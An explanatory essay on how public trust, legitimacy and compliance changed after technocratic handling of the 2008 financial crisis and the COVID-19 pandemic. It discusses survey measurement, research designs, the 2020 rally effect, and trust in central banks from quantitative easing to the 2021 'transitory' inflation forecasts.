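# Public trust and compliance after technocratic crisis management

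## What do trust, legitimacy and compliance mean, and how are they measured?

Technocratic crisis management is the handling of an emergency mainly by unelected experts, or by politicians who justify their decisions by citing expert advice. Governments relied on it heavily in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Both times the public had little say in decisions it had to live with, and commentators warned that people would trust officials and experts less afterwards and cooperate less in the next emergency. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on whether those warnings were right. This evidence matters in any field, including artificial intelligence, where governments may again hand an emergency to specialists.

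In December 2008 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, cut its main interest rate almost to zero. With little room left for further cuts, it used newly created money to buy very large amounts of government bonds and mortgage securities, a policy known as quantitative easing. The Bank of England began to do the same in March 2009. Legislators had set the general aims of both central banks years earlier but did not vote on the purchases.

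Experts were more closely associated with politicians in 2020 than in 2008. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, presented restrictions at televised briefings alongside the government's chief scientific adviser and England's chief medical officer, and his ministers repeatedly said they were following the science. The central bankers of 2008 made decisions themselves, whereas the scientists of 2020 advised ministers, who at least formally made the decisions. A citizen angry about a lockdown could therefore blame the ministers, the scientists or both, which makes it harder to tell whose public standing a survey has measured.

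### Three things that can come apart

Political trust is a person's expectation that a political institution will act well even when nobody is checking. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, add that a person who trusts an institution accepts the risk that it could harm them. They also treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. For example, someone may trust a health department to test a vaccine properly but not to spend money well.

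Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and should be obeyed, even when one dislikes the decision. One possible source is procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, regardless of whether the outcome suits them. Compliance is following a rule or official advice, for whatever reason.

A 60-year-old woman with asthma might think, in the spring of 2020, that the ministers in charge are liars, but still stay at home for eight weeks because she is afraid of infection. Anyone who looked only at her movements would count her as compliant and miss her distrust. Her behaviour also does not show whether she thinks the government's authority is legitimate. She may believe that an elected government has every right to close the pubs, or she may think the whole lockdown is an outrage and stay indoors anyway. If a vaccine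 later takes away her fear, she may start to ignore the rules without having changed her mind about the government.

Trust can also reduce compliance. Someone who trusts ministers to have the outbreak under control may feel safe and go out more. Devine and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust lowered people's sense of danger, and with it their compliance and vaccine uptake. High trust and high compliance often occur together, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

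### Easton's two kinds of support

Most research on these attitudes goes back to the political scientist David Easton, who separated two kinds of support in his book *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). Specific support is approval of what an authority is doing now, and it changes with results. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself, and it is meant to outlast disappointment with particular decisions. Easton described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that helps people tolerate policies they oppose. An emergency might drain that reservoir, but this needs evidence because it doesn't follow from the definition.

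Ten years later, Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, answered critics who doubted that anyone could distinguish specific from diffuse support in practice. He was writing just after the Watergate scandal had forced Richard Nixon from the US presidency, and he used trust in presidents as an example in a footnote. Americans who refuse to trust a particular president have withdrawn specific support, but if they come to distrust all presidents, they have withdrawn diffuse support. Easton thought this change in attitude could be traumatic for a political system, even though the difference in wording is small.

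The critics had a point, however, that specific and diffuse support are hard to measure separately. The two differ in people's reasons for giving support, and a survey answer does not reveal those reasons. Davidson and Parker, who studied the US Congress, gave up on separating the motives. Murphy and Tanenhaus measured diffuse support for the Supreme Court by asking whether it did its job impartially and competently. Easton observed that this might actually measure specific support, which would explain why the answers followed people's views on policy more closely than expected.

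Easton was equally wary of inferring support from behaviour, since people may obey out of fear. He gave the example of Iowa, where researchers had found that willingness to comply with the legislature went together with other signs of support for it. He argued that if the legislature had passed a law that people vehemently opposed and widely ignored, their refusal would not necessarily have meant that they had turned against the legislature.

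Devine (2024) notes in *Does Political Trust Matter?* that trust is usually placed in the middle of this scheme, between attachment to the principles of a regime and approval of the people currently running it. His own results lean towards the diffuse end. He pooled 61 studies and found that trust in parliament, in government and in politicians had much the same links with people's political behaviour and preferences, as if respondents were expressing one general attitude. He also warns that many of the studies combined several institutions into one index, which could hide real differences. Citrin and Elkins, whose work on Britain Easton cites, had found that people were cynical about officials when they disapproved of what those officials were doing, which puts trust nearer the specific end. A survey answer about trust probably mixes both kinds of support in unknown proportions. A fall in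 trust after a crisis may therefore be passing annoyance or the start of something more lasting, and a single survey is not enough to tell which.

### How surveys ask about trust

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, gives respondents a list of institutions and two main answers for each, "tend to trust" or "tend not to trust". The European Social Survey uses a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 10 (complete trust). Other surveys ask how much confidence people have in a named institution, and the long-running election studies in the United States and Britain ask whether people trust the government to do what is right.

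The choice of scale can change the reported level of trust. Suppose that, of 100 people, 35 place themselves at 6 or above on the eleven-point scale, 25 choose 5, and 40 choose 4 or below. If only answers above the midpoint count as trust, 35 per cent trust the government, and net trust, the percentage who trust minus the percentage who do not, is minus 5. If the same people are given the two-answer question instead, the 25 in the middle have to choose. If 15 of them choose trust, the figure rises to 50 per cent and net trust to zero, although nobody has changed their opinion. Comparisons over time are therefore much safer within one survey than between two.

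The choice between "trust" and "confidence" seems to matter less. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested different wordings and response scales between October 2015 and May 2016 (*Statistics on Trust for Methodological Testing from the Opinion's Survey*, 2016). PERITIA, an EU-funded research project on trust, reviewed six large international surveys in *Measuring trust in social surveys*, which cites ONS work that found the two words almost indistinguishable in practice.

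A question can also change its meaning while its wording stays the same. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the share of Americans who trusted "the government in Washington to do what is right" rose sharply, then soon fell back to its old level. Political scientists call this a rally effect, a sudden rise in support for those in office when a dramatic threat appears. *What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure* offers a further explanation, which is that respondents briefly had a much clearer idea of who "the government in Washington" was and what "right" would mean. They may therefore have been answering a more definite question than the year before. The same could have happened in March 2020, when "the government" suddenly meant a few familiar people on television with a single task.

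Measured trust also depends on which institution the question names, although respondents do not seem to judge every body on a long list separately. The PERITIA researchers cite an analysis of 18 institutions in the World Values Survey in which five underlying factors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in answers. But Devine and colleagues found that, during the pandemic, trust in health authorities better predicted vaccination, while trust in government better predicted compliance with other rules. *A crisis of political trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether trust is falling depends on the institution, the country and the period. Questions about experts are especially imprecise. Answers about "scientists" vary with people's education and their contact with science, which suggests that respondents have different people in mind.

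Measured trust also depends on who answers the survey. The survey documented by OECD (2024) received 58,230 valid responses from adults in 30 countries in the autumn of 2023, or about 1,900 per country. A random sample of 1,900 would have a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. But in most countries people answered online, and those willing to fill in an online questionnaire are not a random sample of adults. If people who distrust institutions are also less inclined to answer official-sounding surveys, the results will overstate trust, and a larger sample would not correct this.

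Even when a survey is done well and shows low trust, it remains unclear what respondents mean by it. The usual scales group sceptics, who want to see proof, with people who are convinced that officials behave unethically. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom the PERITIA researchers cite, reads low scores as signs of a "culture of suspicion", because many people who report distrust still rely on the institutions. She also denies that such scores are conclusive evidence of a decline in trustworthiness. Trustworthiness means actually being competent, honest and reliable, so an institution can lose trust without becoming less trustworthy, or keep trust it doesn't deserve.

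Statisticians can check whether a trust question is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. OECD's *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys* calls validity the harder of the two to test and recommends checking whether trust correlates with the social and economic conditions that theory predicts. This is sensible but can become circular. If researchers accept a trust question because its answers correlate with good government, they cannot then present that correlation as a discovery.

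### How researchers observe compliance

The cheapest way to measure compliance is to ask people whether they kept the rules. Nearly all the evidence that Devine and colleagues pooled from 67 studies of the pandemic consists of such self-reports. People may misremember or be reluctant to admit to a stranger that they broke the law. A subtler problem arises when the same questionnaire measures both trust and compliance. Some respondents like to present themselves as good citizens and will report both that they trust the government and that they stayed at home, so the two answers will correlate even if trust has no influence on conduct.

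Phone mobility data avoid that difficulty because they don't rely on people admitting that they broke the rules. In 2020 Google published daily figures on how far visits to shops, workplaces and other places had risen or fallen against a baseline from the first weeks of the year. However, the figures covered only people who carried a phone with location history switched on, and they described whole regions rather than individuals. A researcher could see that people in high-trust regions moved about less, but not whether the trusting people in those regions were the ones staying in. Movement also falls when shops are shut, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that people chose to comply.

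Administrative records, such as vaccination registers or tax files, cover acts that officials have logged, often for almost the entire population. A vaccination register is about the best record of behaviour researchers can hope for, but it does not show why people got vaccinated. If a government requires proof of vaccination to enter restaurants, some people will have been vaccinated so they could eat out. Records of fines are weaker evidence, because the number of fines depends on how many police officers were looking for violations.

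### From correlation to cause

Most studies in this field are cross-sectional, meaning they survey many people once and check whether those with more trust also comply more. They report the result as a correlation, a number between minus one and one, where zero means that knowing a person's trust does not help predict their behaviour. Devine reports that 77 per cent of the estimates he collected were observational correlations of this sort, 17 per cent came from studies that followed people over time, and 6 per cent came from experiments.

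Cross-sectional data cannot rule out two other explanations for the link between trust and compliance. Age may explain the whole link, if older people are both more trusting and more afraid of the virus. Or compliance may increase trust, because someone whose vaccination went smoothly thinks better of the government that arranged it. Devine accepts that this reverse influence affects much of the literature.

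A panel asks the same people the same questions two or more times. Researchers can then compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as upbringing. An early example, *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, followed West Germans from 1974 to 1976. One theory held that people acquire their attachment to the political system when young and that adult experience hardly changes it. Later research has a related idea, the impressionable years from 18 to 25, when political attitudes are thought to form and then last. The German panel did not support the theory of early and fixed attachment. Attitudes to the system responded to satisfaction, so diffuse support was not as independent of performance as the textbook version of Easton's distinction implies. However, the study covered only one country over two years. Panels also lose members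 between rounds, and if the disaffected drop out first, the remaining sample looks more trusting than the country is.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by some event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. It does not require a panel of individuals. For example, two neighbouring regions, North and South, might be under the same stay-at-home advice. At the end of March, North's health agency admits that it has been publishing wrong infection figures, and nothing similar happens in South. The table gives the percentage of residents who stay at home on a working day.

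| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 68 | −12 |
| South | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

Compliance fell by 12 points in North after the admission. It also fell by 5 points in South, where there was no scandal but people were also growing tired of staying in. The estimated effect of the admission is therefore a fall of 7 points. Looking at North alone would overstate this effect, and comparing the two regions only in April would be more misleading, because compliance was still 3 points higher in North, where the agency had been discredited.

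The estimate assumes that North would have followed the same path as South had the agency said nothing. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether the two regions had been moving in parallel in earlier months. If the news also put people in South off, the comparison will understate the effect. The 7 points are also the effect of the admission, which is different from the effect of lost trust. Some residents of North may trust their agency as much as before and go out because the corrected figures show less infection than they had feared. To separate the two effects, a researcher would also have to use the survey questions to measure trust in both regions before and after the admission.

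## How did trust in governments change after 2008 and after COVID-19?

Trust in national governments and parliaments fell across much of Europe in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. In the spring of 2020, it rose in many of the same countries as governments closed schools and told people to stay home. Relying on experts in an emergency therefore doesn't always reduce trust in a government, at least not at first.

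### The fall after 2008

In *Democracy in crisis?*, Armingeon and Guthmann (2014) pooled 78 national surveys from 2007 to 2011 and found that trust in national parliaments fell sharply across Europe. Van Erkel and Van der Meer later used twenty years of Eurobarometer surveys and found that political trust drops when the economy does badly.

According to Eurobarometer figures that LSE (2013) published, the share of respondents in EU countries who trusted neither their national government nor the EU rose from 31 per cent in 2007 to almost 40 per cent in 2011. The increase was nearly twice as large in countries whose governments had agreed to cut spending or make other reforms in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF conditionality). Voters there could still change their government, but a new government would inherit the terms of the loan.

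Two surveys four years apart cannot show whether people were reacting to this loss of control or to the recessions themselves. Governments turn to the IMF when their economies are already in deep trouble, so the loan conditions and the worst recessions arrived together. LSE also treats the increase as damage to diffuse support, but people who were only angry about that year's cuts would have given the same answers.

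Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, estimated the effect of the recession more closely by comparing regions. EU unemployment rose from 7 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2013, but it varied widely even within countries. Between 2012 and 2015 it was 6 or 7 per cent in parts of northern Italy and above 20 per cent in Campania, Calabria and Puglia. In northern Greece it was around 30 per cent, while tourism kept it much lower on the Aegean and Ionian islands.

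The four economists matched regional unemployment with answers to the European Social Survey from 184 regions in 24 countries between 2000 and 2014. They compared each region only with itself over time and made two sets of estimates. The first removes only the changes common to all of Europe in the same survey round. The second also removes the changes common to each of four groups of countries (North, South, East and Centre). The table uses these estimates to show how many percentage points each attitude would change if regional unemployment rose by 5 percentage points.

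| | Europe-wide trend removed | Country-group trends removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in national parliament | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| Trust in politicians | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Trust in the legal system | −2.2 | −0.6* |
| Trust in the European Parliament | −1.7 | −0.3* |
| Trust in the police | −0.2* | +0.6* |
| Satisfaction with democracy | −4.7 | −2.7 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Algan and colleagues call the drop of 1.5 points considerable, though most readers would probably call it modest. It is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. But unemployment rose by far more than 5 points in the worst-hit places. If the relationship is linear, a rise of 15 points would lower trust in parliament by 4 to 5 points on the cautious estimate and about 10 on the other.

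The two columns differ in whether the trend of each country group is removed. Removing it takes out everything southern Europe went through together, including the euro crisis, the spending cuts and the lenders' demands, and leaves only the effect of a region doing worse than others in its group. More than half of the link with trust in parliament then disappears, as does almost all of the link with trust in the European Parliament. Local job losses therefore explain part of the fall in trust, but much of it came from something that whole groups of countries shared. Possible causes include outside conditions on loans and the depth of the national recessions.

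A third factor, such as a corrupt regional government, might still have increased both unemployment and distrust. To address this, Algan and colleagues looked at how much each region had depended on construction before the crisis. Building firms collapsed almost everywhere after 2008, so regions with many of them lost more jobs. For each extra percentage point of a region's economy in construction, unemployment later rose by about 0.67 points more. The part of the rise in unemployment that could be predicted from construction was still associated with distrust of national and European institutions.

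This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, requires that the building boom affected trust only through unemployment. I doubt this holds completely, since a property crash also leaves households owing more than their homes are worth. For their results on voting, the economists checked several other routes, including immigration and education, and found little sign of them, but they accept that they cannot rule them out.

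Distrust in badly hit regions grew selectively. Trust in other people changed little, and unemployment had no clear link with trust in the police or the United Nations. Writing on VoxEU, the same economists infer that Europeans blamed the national and European political establishments for the loss of jobs. This is reasonable, although the survey had no question about whom people blamed. It also did not measure how much power experts had, so a region that lost jobs under an elected finance minister is counted in the same way as one that lost them under an appointed economist.

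### The technocratic cabinets of 2011

In November 2011, two countries went further and put economists in charge of their governments. Prime ministers George Papandreou of Greece and Silvio Berlusconi of Italy resigned within days of each other, while both countries were under heavy pressure from lenders and bond markets. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the European Central Bank, replaced Papandreou, and his ministers came largely from the parties that supported him. Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, replaced Berlusconi with a cabinet that contained no party politicians. Neither Papademos nor Monti had led a party into an election, although both won votes of confidence in parliament.

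Most evidence on public opinion under the two cabinets consists of approval ratings and votes, which are closer to specific support than to trust in institutions. Monti began with very high approval in Italian polls but lost much of it during 2012, as his government raised the pension age and brought back a tax on main homes. In the February 2013 election, his alliance won about a tenth of the vote, while the Five Star Movement, a new party that campaigned against the whole political class, won about a quarter. In Greece, the socialist party Pasok, which had backed Papademos, fell from 44 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 13 per cent in May 2012.

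These results do not show that government by experts reduced trust. Pasok had negotiated the first bailout and imposed the first cuts well before Papademos arrived. The surveys that Armingeon and Guthmann pooled end in 2011, so the decline they found took place almost entirely under elected politicians. In Spain, which party politicians governed throughout, unemployment also passed 20 per cent and voters also moved to a new anti-establishment party, Podemos. Appointing Monti and Papademos may have worsened the loss of trust or briefly slowed it, but the same cuts in the same recession under ordinary ministers might have produced much the same result.

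### The rally of 2020

The pandemic, by contrast, began with a rally effect. In 1970, the political scientist John Mueller had described how support for American presidents rose during international crises. Kritzinger and colleagues (2021), in *‘Rally round the flag’*, stress that such support is expected to grow whether or not the government's policies are wise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of the president rose by 35 percentage points, and the effect lasted for more than a year. Smaller rallies have added 10 to 20 points for a few weeks or months.

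Researchers have proposed several reasons for this rally in trust. Frightened people may turn to whoever has the power to protect them, or they may feel closer to their fellow citizens and to the leaders who represent them. Voters may also hear fewer reasons to distrust the government because the opposition stops criticising it. If that last explanation is right, the rally should be weak wherever the opposition keeps criticising the government.

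Bol and colleagues used a survey that was already running in 15 western European countries when lockdowns began, so they could compare people who answered before their country's lockdown with people who answered after it. Those who answered after it had more trust in government and were more satisfied with democracy. They were also more likely to intend to vote for the party of the prime minister or president, though this difference was smaller. The researchers found no effect of the number of infections over the few weeks they studied, and concluded that people were rewarding governments for taking action rather than rallying out of fear.

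Baekgaard and colleagues found a similar rise in trust among unemployed Danes, using answers collected before and after Denmark announced its lockdown. Having the earlier answers strengthens the study, but unemployed people had no jobs to lose in a lockdown, so trust might have risen less among workers such as waiters and shopkeepers.

Neither comparison rules out the possibility that trust was already rising. Suppose trust is at 50 per cent on 1 March and rises by one point a day because people are watching reports from Italian hospitals. The government announces a lockdown late on 10 March. Trust averages 54.5 per cent over the ten days before the announcement and 64.5 per cent over the ten days after it. Anyone who compared the two averages would credit the lockdown with a 10-point gain, even though it had no effect.

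Schraff found something close to this in the Netherlands. He used a regression discontinuity, which compares people who answered just before and just after a cut-off date while allowing for any underlying trend. The apparent effect of the lockdown was part of a rise in trust that had already begun, and growing infections explained that rise better than the government's announcement did. Trust in other people and worries about the economy usually help to predict political trust, but here they became much weaker predictors. Schraff interprets this as fear of the virus crowding out people's ordinary judgements.

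Oude Groeniger and colleagues studied the same Dutch lockdown using difference-in-differences and did find that the announcement had a substantial effect. Van der Meer and colleagues followed a Dutch panel and found, more in line with Schraff, that fear of infection mattered more than the measures. Support for the government also rose in Sweden, which relied mostly on voluntary advice, so a rally did not require a strict lockdown. I find fear the stronger explanation overall, but it is hard to separate completely from policy, because hearing a prime minister close the whole country is itself frightening.

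Fear of COVID-19 was not enough to raise trust in the French government by much. Kritzinger and colleagues repeatedly surveyed about 1,500 Austrians and, for most of the study, about 2,000 French people online from March 2020 until the summer. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the Austrian government rose from just below 0.5 in January to 0.7 in late March. In France it started at about 0.3 and rose only slightly, even though the French rated the threat to their nation's health higher than Austrians did. The average French rating stayed above 0.8 throughout March and April.

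The two countries differed more clearly in their politics. Every party in the Austrian parliament supported the lockdown, whereas left-wing members of the French parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained. Until early May, more than 70 per cent of Austrians thought their government's measures were appropriate. In France, the most common view was that the government was doing too little, and about 60 per cent of respondents said so in late March and early April.

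Among Austrians who thought the health threat was very severe, supporters of all parties had high trust in the government. In France, seeing the threat as very severe was associated with more trust among the government's supporters and less among its opponents. The French divide may be exaggerated because the Austrian survey sorted people by how they had voted in 2019, while the French survey asked how they would vote at the time. A person who came to trust President Macron in March and therefore planned to vote for his party would have been counted as an existing supporter.

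### How long the rally lasted

In Austria the rally was largely over by mid-July 2020, when trust was again about as far above the French level as it had been in January. Trust fell fastest among supporters of opposition parties. Using panel data, Kritzinger and colleagues found that individuals lost trust as they became less worried about the threat to health and as they went from seeing the measures as appropriate to seeing them as too extreme. Changes in how they saw the economic threat made almost no difference.

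Colloca, Roccato and Russo followed Italians from 2019 to 2022 and found that trust in parliament and political parties rose sharply, but the increase soon faded. Trust hardly rose among populist voters. Trust in non-partisan bodies and international organisations did not rise.

The German rally lasted longer. In *From rally to reality*, Zoch and Wamsler (2024) analysed 21,001 interviews with 6,501 adults from a nationally representative panel. Panel members answered questions about trust in 2017/18 or 2019/20, and again in the winters of 2020/21 and 2021/22. Most early pandemic surveys, by contrast, recruited volunteers online and had no answers from before the outbreak. Respondents rated up to nine institutions from 1 (no trust) to 4 (very much trust): the federal government, parliament, the constitutional court, the EU, the police, banks, the press, television and social media.

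In the first pandemic winter, average trust across the nine institutions in the German survey was 0.14 points above people's earlier answers, or about a third of a standard deviation. The Austrian rise was about four times as large on the same scale, but the German average includes banks and social media, and the German interviews began in September 2020, when the Austrian rally had already faded. The German increase held steady until January 2021 and then began to shrink. By the second winter, the average was 0.09 points below its pre-pandemic level.

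The nine-item average for Germany fell below its pre-pandemic baseline, which makes the result look worse for the government than it was. Trust in the federal government and in parliament fell a long way from its peak, and further than trust in the other institutions, but in the second winter it was still above its pre-pandemic level. Trust in the police and social media had dropped clearly below pre-pandemic levels.

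Even the better result for the government needs careful interpretation. Germans elected a new parliament in September 2021, and Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as chancellor in December, about halfway through the second winter's interviews. Some respondents were probably giving a new government the benefit of the doubt. People with little education and low incomes, who tend to trust less, were also more likely to drop out of the panel, so the level of trust in the second winter may look slightly too high, although Zoch and Wamsler think the losses make their estimates conservative.

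The study is less conclusive about why trust fell. The researchers matched each person's answers with the restrictions in their district. In the full analysis, none of the restrictions has a statistically significant link with trust in the second year, although the abstract attributes the later decline to stricter government policies. Adding the restrictions and personal circumstances to the calculation shrinks the estimated fall from 0.09 to 0.04 points, but raises the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.01 to 0.05. The restrictions may therefore explain half of the decline, all of it or none. When the researchers tested the measures separately, longer restrictions went with more trust in the first year and less in the second, which is consistent with people losing patience.

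The German data stop in spring 2022. In the OECD's autumn 2023 survey, 39 per cent of people across the 30 countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 44 per cent had little or none. We can't tell from these figures whether trust had returned to its pre-pandemic level, because the OECD first ran the survey in 2021, during the pandemic. We also can't use them to extend the German series, which uses a different scale.

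### Why the two crises went differently

Trust may have changed differently after the two crises because people could see the pandemic as an outside threat, while the crash looked like the work of bankers and of the politicians who had failed to supervise them. The Austrian results support this explanation, since trust there rose and fell with the perceived threat to health. France is the main counterexample. The threat was just as foreign there and people thought it more serious, but they did not rally around the government. An outside threat seems to give governments a chance to gain support, but whether they do depends partly on the opposition and on whether people think the response is adequate.

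If blame were the main explanation, lockdowns should have reduced trust in governments too, because ministers openly chose to close businesses. Kritzinger and colleagues suspected that economic worries might raise trust in the government, because it could help, or lower it, because it had caused the damage. They found hardly any link, except that opposition supporters in Austria trusted the government slightly less when their economic fears grew.

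The German panel only partly fits the blame explanation. Zoch and Wamsler suggest that the police lost trust because officers enforced the restrictions, and that the media lost it because they reported the bad news. But the federal government had at least as much to do with the restrictions and still kept some of the trust it had gained. The pattern after 2008 was nearly the reverse, since in regions that lost jobs, trust fell in parliaments and politicians but not in the police. Unhappy people seem to distinguish between institutions, but they don't reliably lose trust in the one that made the decision.

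Duration accounts for some of the contrast, partly because researchers measured trust at different stages of the two crises. The best-known results on 2020 come from the first weeks of the pandemic, while the studies of the financial crisis compare years before it with years deep into it. Surveys at equally short intervals in the autumn of 2008 might also have found small rallies. In Britain, the governing Labour Party had been far behind in the polls but recovered for a while after it rescued the banks that October. By the winter of 2021/22, German trust in most institutions was falling, much as one would expect in a long crisis. Duration does not explain every case, however, since Austria's rally faded within four months.

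Governments also handled the economic costs of the two crises differently. During the euro crisis, many cut spending while unemployment was rising. In 2020 they borrowed heavily to keep people in work, and Germany paid part of the wages of employees whose hours had been cut. In the German panel, trust did not fall measurably among people who went onto these shorter hours or among those who became unemployed. If the state had not supported them, their trust might have fallen, as it had in southern Europe by 2012. No study here tests that directly, and probably few of the Germans in the panel experienced anything as severe as the Greek recession.

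Even after 2008, personal losses explain less of the fall in trust than one might expect. Algan and colleagues found that unemployment was more strongly linked to distrust among people without a degree, who had more to fear from a bad labour market. But trust fell further among older people than among the young, who had suffered more from the rise in unemployment. Retired people had no jobs to lose, but they may have lost trust because they saw their grandchildren out of work.

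## What happened to trust in central banks, from quantitative easing to "transitory" inflation?

Central bank officials set interest rates and buy bonds themselves, so it is clearer who made the decisions than it is with governments in a pandemic. That should make central banks an easier test of how technocratic decisions affect trust, but many people also hold politicians responsible for prices and judge central banks partly on things that no central bank controls.

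### Why legislatures made central banks independent

The usual case for central bank independence is that governments find it hard to keep a promise of low inflation. Suppose a government announces that prices will rise by 2 per cent next year, and unions and employers agree on pay accordingly. Once they have signed, the government can win votes by cutting interest rates before an election. Prices rise by 5 per cent, wages lag behind, and firms hire more people because labour has become cheaper. After one or two such episodes, unions expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for matching pay rises from the start, so the country has higher inflation and no extra jobs.

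Ehrmann's *Trust in central banks* reviews the theory of why trust matters, including a 1983 model in which a central bank does better if it has a reputation for keeping its promises. Governments can get much of the same benefit by letting unelected officials set interest rates. Britain did so in 1997, and EU treaties guaranteed the independence of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro countries.

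This argument applies to a narrow task. Most people want stable prices, anyone can look up the inflation rate, and the main tool is a single interest rate. Even this tool helps savers and hurts borrowers when rates rise.

### Bond purchases and the question of mandate

Quantitative easing lowers borrowing costs less directly than a cut in interest rates. When a central bank buys bonds on a large scale, mostly from pension funds, insurers and banks, bond prices rise. A bond that pays £5 a year yields 5 per cent at a price of £100 but only 4 per cent at £125, so when prices are higher, issuers of new bonds can borrow at lower rates. The sellers also have cash to spend on shares and other assets, whose prices then rise too.

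The first gains therefore went to people who already owned such assets. The Bank of England estimated in 2012 that the richest 5 per cent of British households held 40 per cent of financial assets outside pensions. But without the purchases, unemployment would probably have been higher, which would have hurt poorer people most. Economists at the Bank later concluded that the overall effect on inequality was small, although richer households gained far more in pounds.

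The purchases also blurred the boundary between monetary policy and government finance. The British Treasury agreed to cover any losses, so taxpayers carried the risk of a policy that Parliament had not voted on. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had not shown that its government bond purchases were proportionate, although the EU's own court had approved them. The policy has also long outlasted the emergency. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung* (2026), the Bank of England plans to reduce its government bond holdings to zero by the end of 2034, more than 25 years after it bought the first of them.

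Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, turned such worries into a general theory in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He accepts that legislatures may delegate power to officials whom voters cannot remove, but only under certain conditions. The legislature must set a clear goal so that outsiders can check the results, and the public must broadly agree on it. The goal must also be one on which politicians find it really difficult to keep their own promises. The officials must not make major choices about who gains and who loses.

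Setting interest rates to control inflation nearly meets Tucker's conditions. Buying mortgage securities or company bonds fits them less well, because it favours some borrowers over others. Tucker therefore wants legislatures to decide in advance what a central bank may buy and how far it may go in an emergency. Congress moved in this direction in 2010, when it restricted emergency lending by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), but it did not change the Fed's power to buy government bonds.

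Some critics think Tucker's conditions are too lenient on central banks. The political theorist Jens van 't Klooster argues that central bankers cannot avoid choices with large distributive effects, which makes it hard to confine them to technical matters. Leah Downey, another political theorist, wants elected legislatures to revisit monetary policy regularly instead of setting a mandate once. A practical objection to stricter conditions is that few legislators in 2007 could have listed what central banks would need to buy a year later.

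Trust surveys give some reason to doubt that the public draws the line where Tucker does, though they can't settle this dispute about who has the right to decide. Ehrmann cites an experiment by Eickmeier and Petersen in which consumers trusted the ECB more after reading about its work on climate change, a subject well outside a narrow reading of its mandate. But he also cites Dutch research in which unconventional policies such as bond purchases tended to lower trust.

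### The European Central Bank after 2008

Net trust in the ECB stayed at around 20 to 30 per cent for the bank's first decade, then fell to about minus 20 during the financial and debt crises. It recovered slowly and by late 2023 had not returned to its old level.

Bond purchases are unlikely to have caused most of this fall. The ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale only in 2015, well after trust had collapsed, and trust slowly improved in the following years. Banking trouble is a more likely cause. Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca found that the severity of each country's banking problems accounted for much of the loss of trust there.

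People also seem to have judged the ECB on their own country's economy, although its task is to keep prices stable across the whole euro area. Bursian and Fürth, whose work Ehrmann reviews, found that trust rose with economic growth and fell with unemployment and government debt. After accounting for these conditions, they found that missing the inflation target had no measurable effect on trust. However, their data end in 2010, and the misses up to then had been small. Later research suggests that inflation affects trust once it is high enough to worry people.

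Ehrmann includes the pandemic among the crises in which trust in central banks fell quickly, but the ECB's own figures do not fit this well. Dreher (2024) reports in *Trust in the ECB* that trust rose from 2020 to mid-2021, much as trust in many governments had risen at the start of the pandemic. Net trust then turned negative in early 2022 and recovered to its pre-pandemic level. In October and November 2023, 43 per cent of respondents in the euro area trusted the ECB, 42 per cent did not, and 15 per cent did not know.

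This near-even split comes from a Eurobarometer question with only two answers, which makes opinion look more divided than it was. In the ECB's own Consumer Expectations Survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, most people chose a number from 5 to 8. The average in December 2023 was just above 5, close to its level in April 2020.

The share of people with no trust in the ECB, who gave it a score of zero, rose from about 9 per cent in 2020 to 12 per cent in December 2023. Almost 80 per cent of those who gave a zero in one month did so again in the next. But their distrust may not have been specific to the ECB, because similar shares gave zeros to the European Parliament, the United Nations and their national central banks. The correlation between trust in any two institutions in the survey was above 0.72. Dreher therefore warns against interpreting trust in the ECB on its own.

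### The "transitory" judgment of 2021

American consumer prices rose by 4.2 per cent in the year to April 2021. The Fed, which aims for 2 per cent on a slightly different measure, said that month that the increase largely reflected "transitory factors". Its officials thought so because prices had slumped in the spring of 2020, which exaggerated the yearly change, and because shortages of goods such as used cars looked likely to end. In August, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, added that wages were not rising at a worrying pace and that people's long-term expectations of inflation had hardly moved.

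The median forecasts of the Fed's rate-setting committee show how the mistake persisted. They give the percentage rise in prices over each year.

| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| June 2021 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| September 2021 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Each time, the committee raised its current-year forecast a good deal but its next-year forecast only slightly. Inflation in 2022 was nearly 6 per cent. The ECB's staff made a larger error. In December 2021 they forecast inflation of 3.2 per cent for 2022, and it was 8.4 per cent.

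Powell told senators on 30 November 2021 that it was time to retire the word "transitory". The Bank of England raised interest rates in December, when British inflation was already above 5 per cent. The Fed followed in March 2022 and the ECB in July. Some central banks had also constrained themselves with forward guidance, advance notice of where interest rates are likely to go. The Reserve Bank of Australia had indicated that it did not expect to raise rates before 2024, but raised them in May 2022.

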